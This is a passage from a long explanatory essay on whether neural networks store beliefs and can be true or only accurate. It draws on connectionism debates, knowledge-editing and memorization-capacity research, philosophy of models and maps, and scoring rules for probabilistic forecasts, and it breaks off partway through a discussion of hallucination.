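Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, drew a radical conclusion from superposed storage. They trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 73 parameters. Their argument is about human belief, and it is conditional:

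1. We ordinarily take beliefs to be separate items with definite contents. A person can gain or lose one and keep the rest, and one belief can cause an inference or an action while another stays idle.
2. In a network such as Network A, no separate part represents each statement. Each weight helps with many statements, and each answer uses many weights.
3. So nothing in the network is a representation of one statement that could cause an answer while the others stay idle.
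4. If human memory works like Network A, there are no beliefs of the kind we ordinarily assume.

They illustrate the first premise with Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. To support the second, they trained another network on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences looked like a record of the added statement. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because networks with different weights can still compute the same thing. But the two-weight memory shows that the point about shared weights still holds.

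Ramsey and colleagues considered several places where a network might store separate beliefs. One was a hidden code in the weights. A word processor may similarly scatter one sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they saw no reason to expect one.

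The beliefs might instead be patterns of activation, but these exist only while the network is processing a statement. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produces the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 in the four hidden units, and every other statement produces a different pattern. Most people, by contrast, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it.

A disposition to produce the pattern does last. Ramsey and colleagues object that dispositions in such a network cannot be separately active or idle. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs, and either fact would expose the butler's story as a lie. If he concludes that the butler lied, we assume there is a fact about which belief led him there. In Network A the same weights underlie all the dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues argue that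 it makes no sense to say one of them contributed and another did not.

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) rejects the step from the second premise to the third, because something can be spread out and still be a cause. For example, geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as one item with one effect, even if biochemists have no reason to treat its molecules as a unit. Egan also mentions a simple network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel that can gain or lose a single representation even though it stores that representation in a distributed way.

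The two-weight memory supports her view of gaining and losing beliefs, since we changed the fact about Kraków and left the other alone. The evidence is more mixed on which beliefs are active. The reading for Kraków is the sum of -1 from one stored fact and 0.6 from the other. We can therefore ask what each fact contributed, but any fact with an overlapping key contributes something. Clouseau's belief about the train, by contrast, is supposed to be able to play no part in an inference.

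### Finding a fact and changing it

The second premise describes one kind of network, but researchers can check whether it also fits a language model. They have mostly studied the feed-forward parts of the transformer, which process each token's numbers separately. A feed-forward part consists of units like the extra one in the bent model of air temperature. A unit's incoming weights determine which inputs activate it, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds when activated. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed treating the incoming weights as a key and the outgoing weights as a value. They found that keys in a language model responded to recognisable patterns in text, and that values in the later layers tended to favour words likely to follow those patterns.

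A layer of this kind can store the facts about our two cities in separate units. One unit has Warsaw's key and the other has Kraków's. Each unit takes the dot product of its key with the input, subtracts 0.6 and replaces any negative result with zero. The outgoing weights are 2.5 and -2.5. For Warsaw the first unit gives 0.4 and the second gives 0, so the output is 1. For Kraków the output is -1. Deleting the second unit removes the fact about Kraków without affecting the one about Warsaw. This layer uses eight parameters instead of two.

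Real layers seem to lie between these extremes. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by overlapping them, and *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) cites evidence that large networks represent individual training examples this way too. So there is no general reason to expect or to rule out a separate unit for each fact.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published causal tracing, a method for locating single facts. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which recovered the answer. Middle-layer activations at the end of the name had a strong effect, much of it through the feed-forward parts. The team then edited the feed-forward weights there so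 that the key for a subject returned a new value, while the results for other keys changed as little as possible. Adding 1.75 to one weight of our memory follows the same idea. One of the team's edits made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the prompt was worded differently.

If tracing shows where a network stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers that tracing identifies. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this by predicting an edit's success from the choice of layer alone, then adding the tracing result for that fact. The tracing result explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success, and the link was clearest on a task where the model received the same noisy names as in tracing. Editing five layers instead of one made little difference.

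A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited weights held the fact beforehand. In the two-unit layer, we could make the network classify Kraków as a capital by changing the outgoing weight of its unit. We could also leave both units alone and have a later layer add 2 whenever the input is Kraków. The output would be 1 either way, but in the second case the two-unit layer would still store the old fact.

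Editing one fact can also require changing others. If Kraków becomes the capital of Poland, Warsaw is no longer the capital. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) proposed testing whether a change to one belief also changes the beliefs it entails and leaves unrelated ones alone. In our two-weight memory, the reading for Warsaw was still 0.4 after the careful edit and 1.24 after the careless one, so either way the memory had two Polish capitals.

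In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues edited the weights of language models to change facts such as who the British prime minister is, then asked questions that depended on those facts, such as who the prime minister's spouse is. The edited models usually gave the new fact when asked for it directly, but often got the dependent questions wrong. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in the same year that putting the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged gave more consistent results than editing did.

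An edited state that fails in this way may still be a belief. Ramsey and colleagues point out that a person can believe for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still keep searching the bedroom. But most people who hear that a country's capital has moved infer, without being told, that the old city is no longer the capital.

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026), a position paper, argues that the fault lies in storing knowledge as statistical associations between strings. According to the paper, nobody can isolate and update single beliefs in such a system, and the system replaces entailment with similarity. The first claim is too strong if it means that no one can change a single answer, since Meng and colleagues' edits did that across different wordings. The second claim fits our memory, where raising Kraków also raised Warsaw because their keys are similar, although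 logic required Warsaw to fall. The paper accepts that a pure language model would refute its position if the model kept its probabilities coherent across paraphrases and translations and carried them over to whatever they entailed.

When the new fact is in the prompt, the network represents it in its activations, which are also where researchers have had most success in reading a network. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, a personal essay, reports that several models given the text "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" held the colour in one part of their activations and used another part to select between Anna's view and the real one. It also reports that changing the second part switched the answer without altering the stored colour. If this result holds up, a network can have contents that affect one answer but not another, which Ramsey and colleagues could not find in Network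 A. But these contents last only while the text is in use, so they cannot serve as a long-standing belief about kangaroos.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Even without knowing where a network keeps each fact, researchers can measure how much it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with invented people. For each person, a program randomly chose a birth date from 67,200 possibilities, a birth city from 200, a university from 300, a major from 100, an employer from 263 and one of two pronouns. Since picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, each person comes to

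log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits,

the figure that *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives in its own version of the test. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but this adds nothing because it follows from the employer.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 124 million parameters could store the details of about 5 million people, not counting their names.

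These bits measure knowledge only in a special sense, because none of the people exist. A model would need as many bits to store a false birthday for Abraham Lincoln as the true one, so its capacity doesn't measure whether the information it stores is true.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. Someone who hasn't seen the string has a 1 in 2,048 chance of guessing the next token. If a trained model gives the actual token a probability of one half, specifying that token takes only 1 bit, so the model has supplied the other 10. Morris and colleagues added up these savings and kept enlarging the dataset until the total stopped growing. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits,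 the content of some 36,000 strings. Overall, they estimate that models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Biographies of invented people | Random strings of tokens |
| What counts as stored | Details such as birth dates and employers | Any saving in the bits needed to specify the string |
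| Amount of training | 1,000 appearances of each fact | A million steps of 2,048 strings |
| Result | About 2 bits per parameter | About 3.6 bits per parameter |

The two results are compatible. A random string contains only what the model has to memorise, so every saving counts towards the total. The biographies came in varying sentences, so the models also had to learn how English expresses a birthday or a job, and that learning doesn't count. The amount of training also differs, since a million steps would present each of 36,000 strings about 57,000 times. This may matter less, because Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training beyond 1,000 appearances would add much.

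Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from models before quantization, which means storing trained parameters with fewer digits. They tested quantization separately and found that 8-bit parameters kept the full capacity, while 4-bit parameters kept only 0.7 bits each. Morris and colleagues mistakenly say that the 2-bit estimate was made through quantization. The two studies also measured different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) calls the higher figure from Morris and colleagues a refinement of the lower one.

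Capacity also depends on what the parameters are attached to and how long they are trained. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original model unchanged. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, an adapter stored 2.00 bits of random text per adapter parameter. This is a lower bound, because training was short and the measure counts a string only once the adapter has reduced its encoded length below 704 bits. In some runs, the adapter reduced the encoded length of unseen random strings from 1,068 bits to about 840, so it had learned something about random text in general, but its measured storage was still zero.

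Another test, by Allen-Zhu and Li, used mixture-of-experts models, which divide some of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. Models with 32 groups used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet their capacity to store facts was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models. A parameter can therefore help to store a fact even when the network does not use it to produce the current answer. This counts against a general version of Ramsey and colleagues' second premise, because facts in unused groups stay idle, though facts within one group may still share weights.

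Limited storage also affects what a network learns. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per token. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data, they memorised less of each passage and predicted new text better. The fitted line is an extreme case, because two parameters cannot store four separate readings. A curve with four parameters could pass through all four exactly, so it need not capture the steady cooling.

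### Memorised strings and usable facts

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small language models still write rare words they can no longer define. So producing a string is weak evidence that a model has stored anything about the string's subject.

Yetman explains the difference with look-up tables. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, but a system that represents numbers and can multiply them will have an answer. Yetman argues that language models are more than look-up tables, and cites a study in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a model sixty colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random. When they rotated the whole set, which made every pairing unfamiliar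 but kept the relations among the colours, the model scored 36%, a result that a memorised list of codes and names cannot explain.

A system can also handle new inputs for the wrong reason. Yetman imagines a translator that groups English words by the pairs of letters in them. Having learned that "kitten" is "chaton" in French, it also translates "kitty" as "chaton", because both words contain "ki", "it" and "tt". Yetman counts this as using representations, since the system compares the new word with stored features, but leaves open what the representations are about. Here they are about spelling, so the translator would also translate "kitchen" as "chaton", because it too shares three pairs with "kitten".

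The clearest evidence that a network can store a text without storing its facts in a usable form comes from an earlier experiment with invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model on one biography for each of 100,000 people. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. The model could reproduce the biographies, but its accuracy on the new questions was close to zero, even with larger models and longer training.

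The model could learn to answer questions about people it had only read about when the biographies came in several wordings or with their sentences in a different order. It could also learn this from one biography per person if it saw the questions about half of the people during pretraining rather than afterwards. It then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly.

Probes suggested why the wording matters. In a model trained on several differently worded versions of each biography, the activations at a person's name already contained the person's birth city and employer in a form that a nearly linear probe could read. In a model trained on only one version, this information was spread across the other words of the biography. Such a model could produce the birth city after the right run of sentences, but not from the name alone, which is all that a question supplies.

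A network can therefore store many bits, or repeat a sentence, without having stored a fact that it can use. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that how a network learns about some people affects how well it can use facts about others. When they varied the biographies of only some people, whom they called celebrities, the model became much better at answering questions about everyone else, although each of those people still had a single biography.

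## Whether a model can be true or only accurate

A sentence can state someone's birth city or employer, so it is clear what would make a network's record of such a fact true. The fitted line consists of two numbers that together give a temperature for every height, and it contains no fact of this kind. It misses all four readings by 0.2 degrees. Whether it can be true depends on what kinds of thing can be true or false, which philosophers call truth-bearers. The usual candidates are sentences, beliefs and propositions. A proposition is what two sentences share when they mean the same thing.

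Scientists often don't count models among the things that can be true. In *Models and the locus of their truth*, Mäki complains that economists give two evasive answers to critics of their unrealistic assumptions. One is that every model is false, because it leaves out most of the world and distorts the rest. The other is that models are neither true nor false. In *Models and Truth* (2009), he adds William Wimsatt's suggestion that false models can be a means to true theories. Mäki himself thinks that some models are true.

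### Truth in a model and truth about it

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, argued in 1988 that models are neither true nor false. For Giere, a model is an abstract object, distinct from the equation that defines it. Here the model would be an imaginary column of air whose temperature is exactly 15 - 6.5h. This imaginary air is at 8.5 degrees at 1 km only because the equation defines it that way. To claim anything about the mountain, someone has to add what Giere calls a theoretical hypothesis, a true or false claim that the real air resembles the imaginary air in certain respects and to a certain degree. For the same model, the hypothesis that the two temperatures differ by less than 0.3 degrees agrees with all four readings, and the hypothesis that they differ by less than 0.1 degrees agrees with none.

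Often we don't need the imaginary air, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes John Norton's distinction between approximation and idealization. An approximation is an inexact description of a real thing, such as a report that a clock's pendulum has a period of roughly two seconds. Idealizing means introducing a second, imaginary thing, such as a pendulum with a weightless string. Giere's account suits idealizations. But a climber who writes that the temperature is roughly 15 - 6.5h is describing the real mountain, and her statement is true or false without any comparison between the real air and an imaginary column of air.

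Mäki argues that even a highly idealized model can contain truth. His example is a model of farming that Johann Heinrich von Thünen published in 1826. Von Thünen imagined a single town on a flat, evenly fertile plain with no navigable river and no contact with the outside world. Farmers who want the highest income then settle in rings around the town. The inner rings supply milk and vegetables, which spoil, and timber, which is heavy. Grain comes from further out, and livestock from the outermost ring, since animals can walk to market. Von Thünen knew that no real region fits these assumptions. He left out rivers, hills and differences in soil to isolate the effect of distance.

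According to Mäki, the part of this model that can be true is the mechanism by which distance affects what farmers grow, through transport costs and land values. That part is true because a similar mechanism operates in real regions, alongside many other influences. The model's false assumptions don't undermine this truth, because von Thünen never put them forward as claims about real farms. They even help him isolate the effect of distance, which rivers and hills would hide.

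A reader cannot tell from a model alone which of its parts its user means as claims about the world. Von Thünen explained which parts he meant in the surrounding text, which Mäki calls the commentary. The commentary also helps to settle what the model is about. Von Thünen's rings of farmland look more like ripples in a pond than like most real countryside, but his commentary makes clear that the model is about farmland.

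Whether the fitted line is true or only accurate also depends largely on what people say about it. The readings fall by 6.9 degrees over the first kilometre, 6.5 over the second and 6.1 over the third. If we take the readings as correct, we can check four claims that someone might base on the line.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The temperature is exactly 15 - 6.5h | False at all four heights |
| The temperature is within 0.3 degrees of 15 - 6.5h | True at all four heights |
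| From 0 to 3 km, the air cools by 6.5 degrees per kilometre on average | Exactly true |
| The air cools by the same amount in each kilometre | False |

The line misses every reading but gets the average cooling exactly right, because it is 0.2 degrees too low at both the bottom and the top. In Mäki's terms, this is a partial truth, because the line matches the air in one respect. The claim about 0.3 degrees is an approximate truth, which concerns how close the match is.

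Letting users choose which part of a model to assert can make it too easy to call the model true. The line T = 100 - 6.5h gives a temperature of 100°C at the foot of the mountain, yet its user could call it true by saying she meant only the slope. That would be fair if she had said so in advance, because someone who wants the rate of cooling doesn't need the starting temperature. If she says so only after seeing the readings, she has chosen the claim to fit the result. Calling a model true therefore tells us little until its user has committed to a claim.

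Once a modeller has specified which part of a model is relevant, Giere and Mäki disagree about little. Giere would count it as true that the air resembles the model in its average cooling, and Mäki would call the model true in that part. If either is right, so is the other. Mäki also suggests a compromise in which a sentence expresses the relevant part, and the sentence is what is true. He disagrees more with the pragmatist proposal that a model is true if it serves its purpose or persuades its audience, because false models can do both.

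### Reading a small map

Maps are a useful test because people often find mistakes in them, even though they are not sentences. They are also relevant to neural networks, whose activations may be more like a map than a list of statements. Here is a map of an invented valley, with north at the top.

| | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Hut | | Spring |
| South | | Bridge | |

Suppose the valley has a hut, a spring and a bridge where the map shows them, and also a second hut in the south-east, which the mapmaker left out. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi proposed rules in 1999 for deciding whether such a map is true. Their maps consist of coloured regions, so we can treat each symbol as a colour that fills its square. A region works like a name, since it stands for a place, and a colour works like a predicate, since it stands for a property such as having a hut. All the regions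 of one colour make up a layer, which is true if it meets two conditions:

1. Every place that it colours has the property.
2. No other place on the map has the property.

A whole map is true if all its layers are true. The spring and bridge layers are true, but the second hut makes the hut layer false, so the map is false.

Under these rules, the map amounts to 18 yes-or-no claims, one for each of three features in each of six squares. Of these, 17 are correct, so we could also call the map 94% accurate. That percentage depends on how finely we divide the valley. If the map had four times as many squares and still left out only that hut, 71 of its 72 claims would be correct, or 99%.

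The mistake in our map is an empty square. Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, uses such cases to argue that maps do not apply predicates to things as sentences do. The sentence "There is a hut in the north-west" is true of our valley whether or not there is a second hut. But if a map marks a feature anywhere, readers take places without the mark to lack that feature, which Rescorla calls the Absence Intuition. He concludes that placing a symbol on a map composes meaning differently from attaching a predicate to a name.

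Ian Pratt's 1993 rules are closer to language. As Camp explains them in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, a single symbol is true if the thing it stands for is in the right place, and the whole map is true if every symbol is true and nothing of the same kinds is missing. Under these rules, our map has three true symbols but is false as a whole. Pratt traces the condition that nothing is missing to a general habit of drawing conclusions from what someone leaves out. If a host lists the guests at a dinner, people assume that nobody else came.

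Camp thinks the meaning of an empty space on a map varies with the map's purpose. If she sketches the way from a hotel to a party and marks a petrol station just before an important turn, nobody will conclude that the route has no other petrol stations. The missing hut may therefore not be a mistake on a sketch of the way from the hut to the bridge, but it could be a dangerous one on an official map of mountain shelters. This weakens Rescorla's argument, since listeners draw similar conclusions from what a speaker omits, and those also depend on the occasion.

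Camp agrees with Rescorla that maps do not predicate, but mainly for other reasons. In her view, we build propositions by combining a few elements at a time. The operation that combines them is very general and can apply again to its own results. It also treats the elements differently, so "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" differ in meaning although they contain the same words. A map symbol can only place something somewhere, so we cannot use the valley map to state that there is a hut without giving it a location, or that every hut anywhere has a spring beside it. A mapmaker could use stripes for "either a hut or a spring", but that gives a mark a new meaning instead of combining the marks in a new way.

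Maps have a compensating advantage. If the hut moves from the north-west to the south-west, we can't move its symbol without also changing its distance and direction from the spring and the bridge. In a list of sentences, we could correct "The hut is in the north-west" and forget to correct "The hut is further north than the bridge". Camp takes this automatic updating as evidence that a map is not a set of claims joined by "and". Casati and Varzi join their layers in that way, so each layer could be on its own sheet of paper. But only a map with all the layers on one sheet shows directly how far the hut is from the spring.

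Camp still allows that maps can be true. She suggests that a map is true if some region of the world contains the things it marks in an arrangement that preserves the relevant spatial relations. She also discusses Tim Crane's argument that pictures can only be accurate, because truth is absolute and accuracy comes in degrees. Camp agrees that truth and accuracy differ, but she observes that people often judge maps true or false and often judge books for accuracy, even though books consist of sentences.

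### A rule for every place at once

In *Maps and Meaning*, Blumson raises a different objection to Casati and Varzi's theory: nobody could learn it. People can understand endlessly many new maps, but on this theory someone who knows what two layers represent can understand only four maps: one with each layer alone, one with both and, debatably, one with neither. Knowing n layers gives 2ⁿ maps, which is still finite. If a mapmaker moves a coastline by a millimetre, the sea fills a new region, and readers would have to know what that region stands for before they could understand the map. A system of coordinates would solve the problem, but Blumson points out that it would fix what whole maps represent directly, with no need for layers.

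The fitted line avoids the problem because one rule covers every height, so nobody has to learn its values at 1.5 km and 1.51 km separately. A representation therefore doesn't need a separate part for each thing it gets right.

In *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning*, Greenberg proposes a general rule that a map is accurate if someone could produce it by projecting the landscape onto a flat surface from a certain viewpoint, usually overhead, and marking the features by the conventions of that kind of map. Distances on an accurate map don't have to be proportional to distances in the world, though many philosophers had assumed they do. Suppose a summit is 3 km above a village and the map shows them 4 km apart. The straight-line distance between them is 5 km, because 3² + 4² = 5². The proportional rule would count the map as inaccurate, but Greenberg's rule doesn't, because an ordinary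 map without contour lines gives no information about height.

Greenberg also separates a map's content from its target, which is the time and place that someone uses the map to describe. An accurate map of Vermont in 1800 does not become inaccurate because a town has since grown. But someone who uses it to describe Vermont today gives the same content a target it doesn't fit.

### Two vocabularies

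If maps have conditions for being right, part of the remaining dispute is about what to call those conditions. The philosopher Tyler Burge uses "veridicality" for getting things right in general. He calls it truth when the representation is propositional and accuracy when it is not. If Camp is right that maps are not propositional, then in Burge's terms even a perfect map of the valley would be accurate but not true.

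Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, holds that every representation, including maps and pictures, has truth conditions. He means that each one divides the ways the world might be into those that verify it and those that don't. He grants that a picture's truth condition can be hard to put into words, but only because it is so dense and complex.

Much of this disagreement is verbal. If the valley map is meant to show every hut, it would fit a valley with one hut but not the actual valley, which has two. Burge would call the map inaccurate and Papineau would call it false, but the choice of word doesn't change any fact about the valley. Greenberg prefers "accurate", but he defines a map's content by the conditions under which it is accurate, just as linguists define a sentence's content by the conditions under which it is true. Burge uses the two terms to mark the form of a representation,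 whereas the ordinary contrast treats truth as all or nothing and accuracy as a matter of degree. The sentence "The temperature is 8.5 degrees" can be very nearly right and still be propositional.

Some disagreements remain whichever words we use, including one about what a system can do with its representations. If Camp is right about how maps are structured, a system with only ordinary maps could hardly represent that every hut has a spring beside it, or that the path is closed if the bridge is down, however accurate its maps were.

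Papineau's division of possibilities into those that verify a representation and those that don't also requires a limit on how much error the representation allows. A map that puts a river ten metres too far west may be good enough for a hiker but not for an engineer building a bridge. The purposes of a paper map's users can set this limit, but nobody has specified one for a pattern of activations.

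The largest disagreement is about which systems represent anything. Burge distinguishes representing from merely registering information. A bacterium has states that reliably vary with light, as is their function, but he denies that these states can be accurate or inaccurate. Papineau's teleosemantic theory would seem to count such a state as a representation if its function is to steer the bacterium towards light. Burge's standard is harder to meet, and a model's activation could fail it even if it carries useful information.

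### Comparing the map with the territory

Maps are also a popular metaphor for explaining truth itself. In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky treats beliefs as a map and reality as the territory. A belief is true if reality is the way the belief represents it, which is a version of the correspondence theory. He illustrates this with a well-known test for children. Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Children under four expect Sally to look for it in the box when she returns, because they do not yet distinguish where the marble is from where Sally believes it is.

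Yudkowsky raises the objection to his own account that every judgment about truth takes place in someone's mind. When Anne judges that Sally is wrong, she compares her belief about what Sally thinks with her own belief about the marble. Both are beliefs, so it may seem that nobody ever compares a belief with reality itself. Yudkowsky replies that people's beliefs determine what they predict, but only reality determines what happens. For example, a man who believes he can fly may step off a cliff, but he will still fall.

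Another LessWrong post, *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, raises a related objection. Anyone who defines truth as a match with a territory must assume that the territory exists before having any standard for judging whether that assumption is true. The post proposes that beliefs are true to the extent that they predict experience, which is all we are forced to rely on.

The two accounts lead to different conclusions in the mountain example. The line T = 17 - 6.5h, fitted to readings from the sun-warmed thermometer, seems as true as the original line if truth means predicting experience, but it gives temperatures higher than the air's. A defender of the predictive account could answer that the line fails to predict what the climber could have read on a thermometer in the shade.

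That answer makes truth depend on every experience anyone could have, and Yudkowsky describes a case where this is not enough. If we send a particle of light into the space between galaxies, the expansion of the universe will eventually carry it so far away that it can never again affect anything we observe. It still seems true that the particle continues to exist rather than vanishing at that point.

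The objection is right that nobody has direct access to the world. The climber compares the line with thermometer readings, and if she doubts one thermometer, she can only turn to another instrument. This limits how she can find out whether the line is right, but it does not show that being right means agreeing with an instrument. Two thermometers can disagree whatever she believes, and when they do, she has reason to think that at least one of them gives the wrong air temperature.

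A reader makes a similar point in the comments on the post, using the Game of Life, a simulation in which every square of a grid is either on or off. Creatures inside a large enough grid could never list the state of every square, but they could claim that the squares always follow four particular rules, and they would be right or wrong. The post's author replies that the creatures can only infer the rules from the inside, and that it is risky to reason as if they could see the whole grid. This is sensible advice about how confident to be, but a claim can be false even if nobody can check it.

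Yudkowsky also asks whether we need the word "true", since "Jane believes the sky is blue, and that's true" amounts to "Jane believes the sky is blue, and the sky is blue". He answers that we need it to generalize, as in the claim that, for any city, someone with an accurate map is more likely to reach the airport on time. That claim holds for maps in any format, and his account doesn't require a belief to have the structure of a sentence either.

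### A network with a map inside

In a hypothetical network, the activations for Oslo, Paris and Madrid lie at points that match the cities' positions, except that the point for Madrid is slightly too far east. The network's later layers use the distances between these points to determine which of two cities is nearer to a third. The network has no separate component for the fact that Oslo is north of Paris.

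On Giere's view, a researcher's claim that this arrangement of points matches the real positions to within 100 km would be true or false, but the arrangement itself is neither. So the network could contain an excellent model of Europe without containing any truths about it.

Mäki's view allows part of a network to be true, but only if something specifies which part should be judged for truth, and a network has no commentary that does this. The researcher could write one, but then the content would depend on her interpretation, and she could choose whichever part had turned out to match the world. Perhaps training could specify the part instead. If the loss depended only on which city was nearer, the part to judge would be the order of the distances. Moving Madrid slightly east would not be an error, because it leaves that order unchanged, but it would be an error if the loss depended on exact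 distances. Mäki does not extend his account in this way, and the extension would work only if training can give a network's states content at all.

In Burge's terms, the arrangement would be slightly inaccurate, if it represents the cities and does not merely register information about them. In Papineau's terms, it would be true or false, depending on how much error its function allows. Papineau's theory is about biological functions, so it applies here only if training can take the place of natural selection.

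Camp allows that a computer or a brain could contain a map without using literal distances. Its elements must stand in relations that represent spatial relations, and changing one of those relations must automatically change what the whole represents. A researcher could test a network for this by shifting its point for Madrid and asking how far Madrid is from many other cities. If all the answers changed together, the network would be using something like a map, but if some stayed the same, it would be using something more like a partly corrected list. The edited language models behaved like such a list when they gave a new prime minister's name but still got questions about the prime minister's spouse wrong.

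It would be odd to conclude that the network represents Lisbon as missing from Europe just because it has no point for Lisbon. The Absence Intuition is strong for published maps because readers expect them to be complete, but nothing in this network's task creates that expectation.

A perfect arrangement of cities would not by itself give the network a state that marks the statement "Madrid is north of Paris" as false. The network would also have to represent the statement's claim about the two cities and compare it with their positions on the map.

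## Probability, approximation and nearness to the truth

A map or a fitted line gives one value for each place, which we can compare with the world. Many models output probabilities instead. If a weather model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8, neither rain nor dry weather will make the forecast true or false, since it gave both some chance. We could turn the forecast into a claim that is true or false, such as that it rains on 80% of days like this one, but then we have to decide which days are alike. Statisticians usually score each forecast against what happened and average the scores over many days.

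### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, as with a loss. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, a 0.8 forecast of rain scores 0.2² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose it rains on a fraction q of the days in question and a forecaster says p on each of them. Her average score is

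q(1 - p)² + (1 - q)p² = (p - q)² + q(1 - q).

She cannot change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p = q, so she does best by reporting the real frequency. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The absolute difference between probability and outcome is not strictly proper. Where it rains on 80% of days, a forecaster scored this way averages 0.32 if she says 0.8 and 0.20 if she says 1, so she can lower her average error by exaggerating.

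A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days when she says 0.8, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Where it rains on 80% of days, someone who says 0.8 every day is calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.16. Someone who says 1 on every wet day and 0 on every dry day is also calibrated, and gets a perfect score of 0. A forecaster can therefore be calibrated without knowing much about the weather.

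### What log loss measures

Log loss, the negative logarithm used in pretraining language models, is strictly proper too. Let p(x) be the frequency with which x comes next in the text and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The average loss splits into two parts:

-Σ p(x) log q(x) = -Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. As *Model Selection* (2019) explains, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, so a lower loss means a closer match to the text.

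A model can predict text well and still give false statements a high probability. Suppose that in an invented corpus, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Sydney" 70% of the time and with "Canberra", the right answer, 30% of the time. The best predictor gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7, and its average loss is 0.61, which equals the entropy of the continuations. A network that gave "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 would have an average loss of 3.23, and further training on this corpus would shift probability from the right answer to the wrong one.

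Context can change this result. If the 30% came from reference works and the 70% from casual posts, a network that could use the preceding text to tell the two apart would predict the city perfectly, with zero loss here. Log loss can therefore favour a network that tracks who writes what, including which writers call Canberra the capital. But it favours predicting "Sydney" after a casual post just as strongly as predicting "Canberra" after an encyclopedia entry.

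The 0.7 is exactly right if it represents how often texts continue with "Sydney", but far too high if it represents confidence that Sydney is the capital.

### Confident errors from accurate text

Language models also state falsehoods that nobody wrote, such as an invented birthday for a real person. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would produce them even if the training text contained no errors. They compare producing text with the simpler task of sorting it:

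1. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text comes only from V.
2. Make a sorting test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as in training, and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the model as the sorter. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.
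4. The share of errors in the model's own output is then at least twice its error rate on the sorting test, minus |V|/|E|, minus a calibration gap δ.

The gap δ is the difference between how often the model produces texts it would accept and how often such texts occur in the data. If δ were large, the model could lower its log loss by raising or lowering the probabilities of all those texts together, so training should already have made δ small.

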